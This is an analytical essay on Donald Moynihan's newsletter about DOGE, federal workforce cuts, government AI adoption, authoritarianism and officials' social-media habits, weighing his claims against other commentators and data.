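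This argument doesn't depend on what AI can do, although better AI makes a pooled database more useful and therefore more dangerous. Moynihan may be too pessimistic about the law. In March 2025 a federal judge ordered DOGE staff to delete the personal data they had taken from Social Security, and other courts found that DOGE had seen private records without a legitimate need. The Supreme Court let DOGE back into the Social Security records that June while the case continued. Existing law therefore had some effect, but enforcement was slow and uncertain. New legislation could address that with penalties or independent inspectors.

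### Other views of DOGE and AI

Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI In Government*, agree that the problem is the aims of the people in charge, but they are more hopeful about what others could do with the same tools. For example, AI could translate government services into more languages or do a first review of the documents in disability claims. About 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for decisions on those claims. Sanders and Schneier contrast these uses with DOGE's "AI Deregulation Decision Tool", which was meant to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules.

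They want leaders who serve the public interest, and more transparency about how agencies use AI. Moynihan's civic tech lesson was that publishing code did not make government software better. That lesson is compatible with the call for transparency, because publishing how an agency decides who gets a benefit can still help the public hold it accountable.

Moynihan's posts don't explain why anyone in DOGE thought it safe to fire so many experts before replacing them. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, offer part of an answer. Shortly after the 2024 election, one of them asked a person close to DOGE whether firing expert staff would harm national security. The person replied that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, would arrive in 2026 and make most of those jobs unnecessary anyway. One conversation cannot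 establish what DOGE as a whole believed, and Farrell and Shalizi say the cuts had many other causes. Even someone who accepted the forecast would have had reason to keep the experts until AGI was doing their work.

Farrell and Shalizi also argue that the forecast rests on a mistaken picture of bureaucracy, in which leaders give orders, the lower ranks distort them, and AI will carry them out faithfully. They reply that officials at every level have to balance goals that nobody can measure on a common scale. A public works agency in the 1930s, for example, had to choose between stimulating the economy and getting help to the unemployed immediately. An AI system can propose a balance, but no technical test can show that it is the right one. They add that AI models perform worst on rare and unfamiliar cases, where a human official might realize that the rule itself needs rethinking. This last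 objection may weaken as models improve, but the objection about balancing goals doesn't depend on the technology.

In Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell distinguishes DOGE from many other reformers, which also helps to place Moynihan. DOGE wanted officials to respond to the people at the top, while the other reformers, on both the left and the center-right, want to free officials from excessive rules so that they can respond to the public. The two groups are easy to confuse because both complain about slow government and like new technology.

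Santi Ruiz, who edits the newsletter Statecraft, belongs to the second group but was slower than Moynihan to condemn DOGE. In Statecraft's *50 Thoughts on DOGE*, from early March 2025, he welcomed the arrival of people such as Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, and the effort to modernize the IRS's data systems. He thought it "quite plausible" that smaller staffs and more automation would help some agencies. He also warned against blaming DOGE for everything. The push to shut down the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for instance, came from Vought.

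Ruiz largely agreed with Moynihan about the firings. Probationary employees tend to be younger and better with technology, so DOGE was removing the people that modernization most needed. At the office that enforces export controls on advanced chips, DOGE dismissed about 15 of roughly 500 people, including some whom Ruiz considered the best placed to keep powerful AI out of Chinese hands. He called the damage to USAID "truly egregious" but left his overall verdict open. Moynihan had reached his own verdict by February, and by the end of May he had more evidence for it.

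### Federal AI use since DOGE

A year after DOGE began, Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) examined how DOGE affected the government's plans for AI. The Biden administration had ordered an AI hiring drive in October 2023, and about a quarter of all federal job listings that asked for AI skills dated from 2024 or later. Many of these hires were therefore still on probation when the firings started. DOGE also presented AI as a way to reduce staff, which gave employees a reason to resist it. Its handling of sensitive records made agencies more wary of the data sharing that many AI projects require.

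Brookings drew on job data and interviews with technologists, and it words its findings cautiously. Its evidence cannot show how much AI agencies would have adopted without DOGE. Adoption was already rising quickly before DOGE. *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay expressing concern that government was moving too slowly, notes that the number of AI uses disclosed by civilian agencies more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. The Trump administration has since set up the US Tech Force to recruit technologists for fixed terms, and it buys AI tools for many agencies at once. Brookings thinks short-term recruits will not be enough. Moynihan had similarly argued that government needs permanent technical staff.

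As evidence of the administration's results, a White House official told The Washington Post that the Department of Veterans Affairs, where Lavingia worked, had processed a record 2.5 million disability rating claims in 2025. If so, the department did not become less productive by that measure. The figure alone does not show whether AI, DOGE or the existing staff deserve the credit, or whether the decisions were correct.

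By late 2026, federal agencies were using AI widely with fewer staff. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes an administration that has cut its workforce but plans ambitious regulatory changes, and is turning to AI to make up the difference. In *Government is a messy job*, Monge (2026) expects AI to change much government work but eliminate fewer jobs than headlines suggest. Many tasks consist of handling information, which AI does well, but someone still has to settle conflicts between interests and answer for the decision.

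Agencies' choices about where to use AI bear directly on Moynihan's concerns. Ramos (2026), in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, finds that a significant share of government AI is used to detect fraud, noncompliance and other risks, and that agencies focus less on making benefits easier to get. Eligible Americans miss out on more than $140 billion in federal benefits each year, partly because the paperwork is too hard. Not every program has a fraud rate as low as that of phone fraud at Social Security, and some may have good reason to use AI against fraud. But an agency that measures only the fraud it catches will not notice the eligible people it turns away.

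Critics with very different politics now ask for similar safeguards. Writing for the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group on the left, Brown (2026) argues in *The Live, Dangerous, Lopsided Experiment of AI in Government* that AI is making the government less transparent and accountable. In a commentary for the libertarian Reason Foundation, *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes from their use*, Sill (2026) calls for clear rules, human oversight and enforceable accountability, whether an agency runs the AI itself or pays a contractor to do it.

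## Who read the newsletter and how the press used it, 2025 to 2026

Neither Moynihan nor Substack has published a subscriber count. Schwabish said on PolicyViz in 2026 that the newsletter had "tens of thousands" of subscribers, which is the closest available figure. Reletter lists it at number 199 in Substack's charts but doesn't specify which chart. That ranking appears to date from late 2024, before most of the growth in interest that Moynihan describes, so it is a poor guide to the audience in 2025 and 2026.

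Some readers come from civic tech and state capacity circles. Brian Wanlass, who writes the newsletter *Government Works*, recommends *Can We Still Govern?* alongside Ruiz's *Statecraft* and Pahlka's *Eating Policy*.

Moynihan also wrote some posts for federal employees, such as his advice on the resignation offer, but nobody knows how many employees read it. Public comments wouldn't show how many did, because employees have reason to keep quiet. In *Federal government employees are not ok* (2026), Moynihan reported a survey in which only one in four employees thought they could report wrongdoing without retribution.

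The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that ranks federal agencies as places to work, ran that survey itself after OPM canceled the official 2025 survey, which the law requires. The Partnership put employee engagement and satisfaction at 32%. Comparing this figure with earlier years is risky because the Partnership previously used OPM's data. The questions that asked employees directly about change are a safer guide. More than 58% said they were less engaged than a year earlier, and 36.5% said their unit's services had got worse.

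### Research in the newsletter

Moynihan's academic articles cover many of the same subjects as his posts, sometimes with a different emphasis. In a December 2025 article in *The Forum*, a political science journal, Moynihan (2025) examined how well the civil service learns and solves problems. He accepted that critics are sometimes right to say it can't adapt, then reviewed performance management and the reduction of administrative burdens as two federal efforts at problem-solving. His posts on DOGE spend much less time on the civil service's failings.

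Guest authors bring in other research. In May 2026 Eddy Conroy wrote about the federal student aid application, a notoriously complicated form that now works much better. Two days later Schwabish examined the Agriculture Department's plan to move most of the 1,200 employees of its Food and Nutrition Service to hubs in Dallas, Denver, Indianapolis, Kansas City and Raleigh. The administration had said such moves bring federal services closer to the people who use them.

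Schwabish tested this with census data on SNAP, the main federal food aid program. In the places where the agency has offices now, 14.2% of households receive SNAP, compared with 9.7% in the new locations. All five hubs are in the bottom 20 of the 50 largest cities by this measure. If the department had chosen the top five (Detroit, Fresno, Philadelphia, Milwaukee and Cleveland), the share would have been 27.6%.

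These figures count against the official reason for the move, but they don't show that SNAP recipients will be worse off. States handle SNAP applications, so few recipients would visit either set of offices. Schwabish also acknowledges that the department may have had other reasons, such as property costs or the supply of workers. The likely loss of staff is a more serious problem. Three-quarters of the workers the department told to relocate said they would not go, according to their union.

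Schwabish also thinks the results reinforce suspicions of a political motive. He writes that all five hubs are in states Trump won in 2024, but then correctly lists Denver in a state Kamala Harris won. Four out of five is weak evidence, since 30 of the 50 largest cities are in states Trump won. Picking five of those cities at random would give at least four in Trump states about a third of the time.

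### Citations, interviews and articles

The blog Outside the Beltway quoted Moynihan on the DOGE firings in February 2025. In *A July 21st Tab Clearing* (2026), it recommended his post about Trump nominating his former defense lawyer, Todd Blanche, as attorney general.

Journalists also interviewed Moynihan, though not always because of the newsletter. At the end of September 2025, when many of those who had accepted the resignation offer left the payroll, Reuters quoted him on the loss of experienced staff. The Ford School's *federal workforce* page summarizes his comment, which doesn't mention the newsletter. *The federal government is falling apart* (Benson, 2026) does mention it. Moynihan told Benson to expect problems in emergencies and in the public's routine dealings with agencies such as the IRS and Social Security.

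In February 2025 Moynihan argued in an *Atlantic* article that DOGE would probably slow the government down, according to the Ford School's *DOGE's greatest threats to government productivity and civil service workers* (2025). Later that year he offered the magazine a piece on how far the United States had moved toward authoritarianism, but an editor turned it down. He told PolicyViz that he thought the rejection was a mistake. He published the piece in the newsletter instead, and it became one of his most-read posts of the year.

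That post was "The Authoritarian Checklist", from August 2025. It lists eight things authoritarian governments try to control and argues that the United States had become a competitive authoritarian regime. Almost a year later, Perry Bacon of *The New Republic* based an interview on it, asking Moynihan to score Trump's control of each of the eight from 1 to 10.

Moynihan gave the bureaucracy and the legal system a 9, internal security a 7 or 8 and the military a 6 or 7. He scored businesses, universities and the media together at 5, down from 7 a year earlier, partly because some universities had successfully fought the administration in court. His score for elections had risen from 2 to 3 or 4. Trump had tried to interfere with them, but the states run them.

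Moynihan made the list himself, and the scores are his impressions. His 9 for the legal system covers both the Justice Department, which he considers captured, and the lower courts, which he says have often ruled against Trump. Bacon had expected a lower score because of those rulings.

Moynihan also told Bacon that the government can now in practice fire its roughly two million employees at will, even though the law does not allow it. If he is right, Schedule Policy/Career, the formal change he had warned about for years, matters less than he expected.

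A year into Trump's term, Moynihan argued in *A sprint, not a creep* that Trump was doing quickly what other authoritarian leaders had done over years. He supported this with a chart by John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, and said American democracy was in "free-fall". The decline looks less uniform in Moynihan's scores that July, because one large area had improved and elections were still mostly beyond Trump's control.

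### The clicktatorship

In early January 2026, US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Trump posted photographs of his officials following the operation. In one, the director of the CIA, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defense secretary gather around a laptop, with a feed from X on a screen behind them. Moynihan wondered why people with the world's best intelligence systems were checking social media during a military operation.

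The photographs open his post "Life Under a Clicktatorship", which (Roughly) Daily's *Distracted from distraction by distraction* reprinted at length on January 9. Moynihan argues that researchers have studied how social media affects voters, but that its effect on people in power deserves more attention. Trump first noticed many of his officials because of their posts, and Moynihan thinks they still see the world through social media. He calls this "poster brain" and compares it to alcoholism, which people would worry about in any senior official.

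Moynihan suggests several ways officials' online lives could affect their work. Officials may believe what their online circle believes, their online persona may conflict with their job, and professional standards may slip. His most important claim is that they may also choose an action because it will make good content. His example from abroad is Yoon Suk Yeol, the South Korean president who declared martial law in 2024. Moynihan thinks Yoon sincerely believed online conspiracy theories about election fraud.

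An editor at *The Atlantic* saw the post and asked for a version of it, which appeared by early February as *Donald Trump Has Built a Clicktatorship* (2026). Its new examples included Gregory Bovino, a senior Border Patrol official. Moynihan took the silencing of Bovino on X as a sign that Bovino had lost his influence. Political Wire's *Donald Trump Has Built a Clicktatorship* (2026) quoted a passage on February 3 in which Moynihan writes that appointees make decisions that are "hyper-responsive" to the far-right internet and "view everything as content".

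Another example was Lisa Cook, a member of the Federal Reserve Board whom Trump had tried to fire on Truth Social, his social network. When the Supreme Court asked how she could have contested this, a government lawyer suggested she could have replied there. Moynihan concluded that the administration had reduced due process to "the right to post".

The essay also discusses a picture the White House had posted of a woman arrested after a protest in Minnesota, altered to make her appear to be weeping. Moynihan presumed that generative AI had made the change. He also pointed out that ordinary people can use their phones against the administration. According to the Ford School's *Trump's second term* (2026), he gave the example of bystanders in Minneapolis whose videos undermined the official account of how federal officers had killed a man named Pretti.

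Moynihan shows convincingly that officials care a lot about how they look online, but it is harder to show that this changes their decisions. The staff in the Maduro photographs may have been checking whether news of the operation had leaked, and Trump posted the pictures after he had ordered it. He may also have wanted Cook out for reasons unrelated to Truth Social, in which case the platform explains only how he tried to fire her.

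Documented cases of officials changing a decision because of a reaction online would support Moynihan's argument better than the photographs do. He described something close to this when he told Bacon that employees could lose their jobs if Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, found an old post of theirs. Such cases would not show that officials are addicted, which is a medical claim he doesn't need to make.

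### From documenting damage to proposing reforms

In the second half of 2026 Moynihan wrote more about what should come after Trump. *What Should a Post-Trump Governance Coalition Look Like?* (2026) describes two groups of reformers who rarely talk to each other. One wants to restore the rules that Trump broke, and the other wants a government that can get things done. Moynihan worries that each will overlook the risks of its own approach. New rules could slow agencies down further, for example, while faster agencies with few checks would be useful to another DOGE.

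In *Trauma, Not Dignity*, Moynihan, Resh and Hollibaugh (2026) argue that the administration has shrunk the workforce mainly through resignations, many of which were not truly voluntary. They open with Sheri Mecklenburg, a federal prosecutor who had objected to a case against anti-ICE protesters. She resigned after the case collapsed and wrote publicly that her superiors had forced her out. Her account fits Moynihan's earlier argument that threats can make employees leave without being fired, although one account can't show how common this is.

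After the November midterm elections, Moynihan felt more optimistic. In *The Department of Now* (2026), he acknowledged that the newsletter had mostly documented harm for several years, and he proposed a new federal department to build digital services, improve how agencies deliver benefits and oversee technology contracts. He estimated that DOGE had removed 20,000 technologists from government, and noted that the administration had halved its first-year target for the US Tech Force, to 500 engineers.

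Moynihan wants to do more than restore the US Digital Service and 18F. People who worked in such units told him that they lacked the power to modernize services. He wants a new department that would have more power and would answer to Congress, whereas DOGE answered only to the president. But DOGE also took control of systems inside existing departments, which already had to answer to Congress. Moynihan himself says DOGE ignored the legal limits on it because its staff expected no consequences. A new department would therefore need a Congress willing to enforce the rules it sets.

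### Readers outside the opposition

Most of the outlets that used Moynihan's work were already critical of Trump. Bacon introduced him by saying that Trump was destroying the federal government, and Benson began from the premise that Trump was failing. Lincoln Square, a Substack publication critical of Trump, republished the essay on the governance coalition in August 2026. In December it ran the post on resignations under a new title, *‘Dumbsizing’* (2026). The republished version got 102 likes, compared with 47 for the original, so other outlets may sometimes bring Moynihan more readers than his own newsletter does, though probably readers with similar politics.

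Reuters is the clearest exception, since it supplies news to outlets of every political leaning. However, it used Moynihan as an expert and did not cite a post. There is also a small sign that the newsletter can interest people frustrated with bureaucracy. In the comments at The UnPopulist, a reader who had raised what they called the "Kafka problem" decided to subscribe to the newsletter after a reply linked to one of Moynihan's posts there. No pro-Trump outlet is known to have taken up his arguments. The *Washington Examiner* criticized DOGE in similar ways, but it could easily have done so independently.

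Trump's supporters often dismiss academics as biased. In answer to Bacon, Moynihan said that academic careers reward independence because journals reject shoddy research. This is a better defense of his journal articles than of his newsletter posts, which no reviewer checks. He also said that tenure and a supportive university let him speak more freely than colleagues in Florida or Texas, where he thinks professors could plausibly be fired for similar remarks.

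Moynihan told PolicyViz that universities could ask academics to document the impact of their public writing, for instance by recording page views and who picked it up. Such records would show that people found the work useful, but not that it changed minds or policy. The clicktatorship essay is the best-documented case of influence, because an editor read a post and commissioned an article based on it.

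The newsletter's influence on government is much harder to trace. The administration dropped its Social Security phone plan after widespread objections, and Moynihan was only one of many critics. If Congress ever creates something like the Department of Now, it will be just as hard to credit him because, as he says himself, Amira Boland and Tara McGuinness have proposed a Department of Services, and three other reformers have called for a Department of Digital Services.
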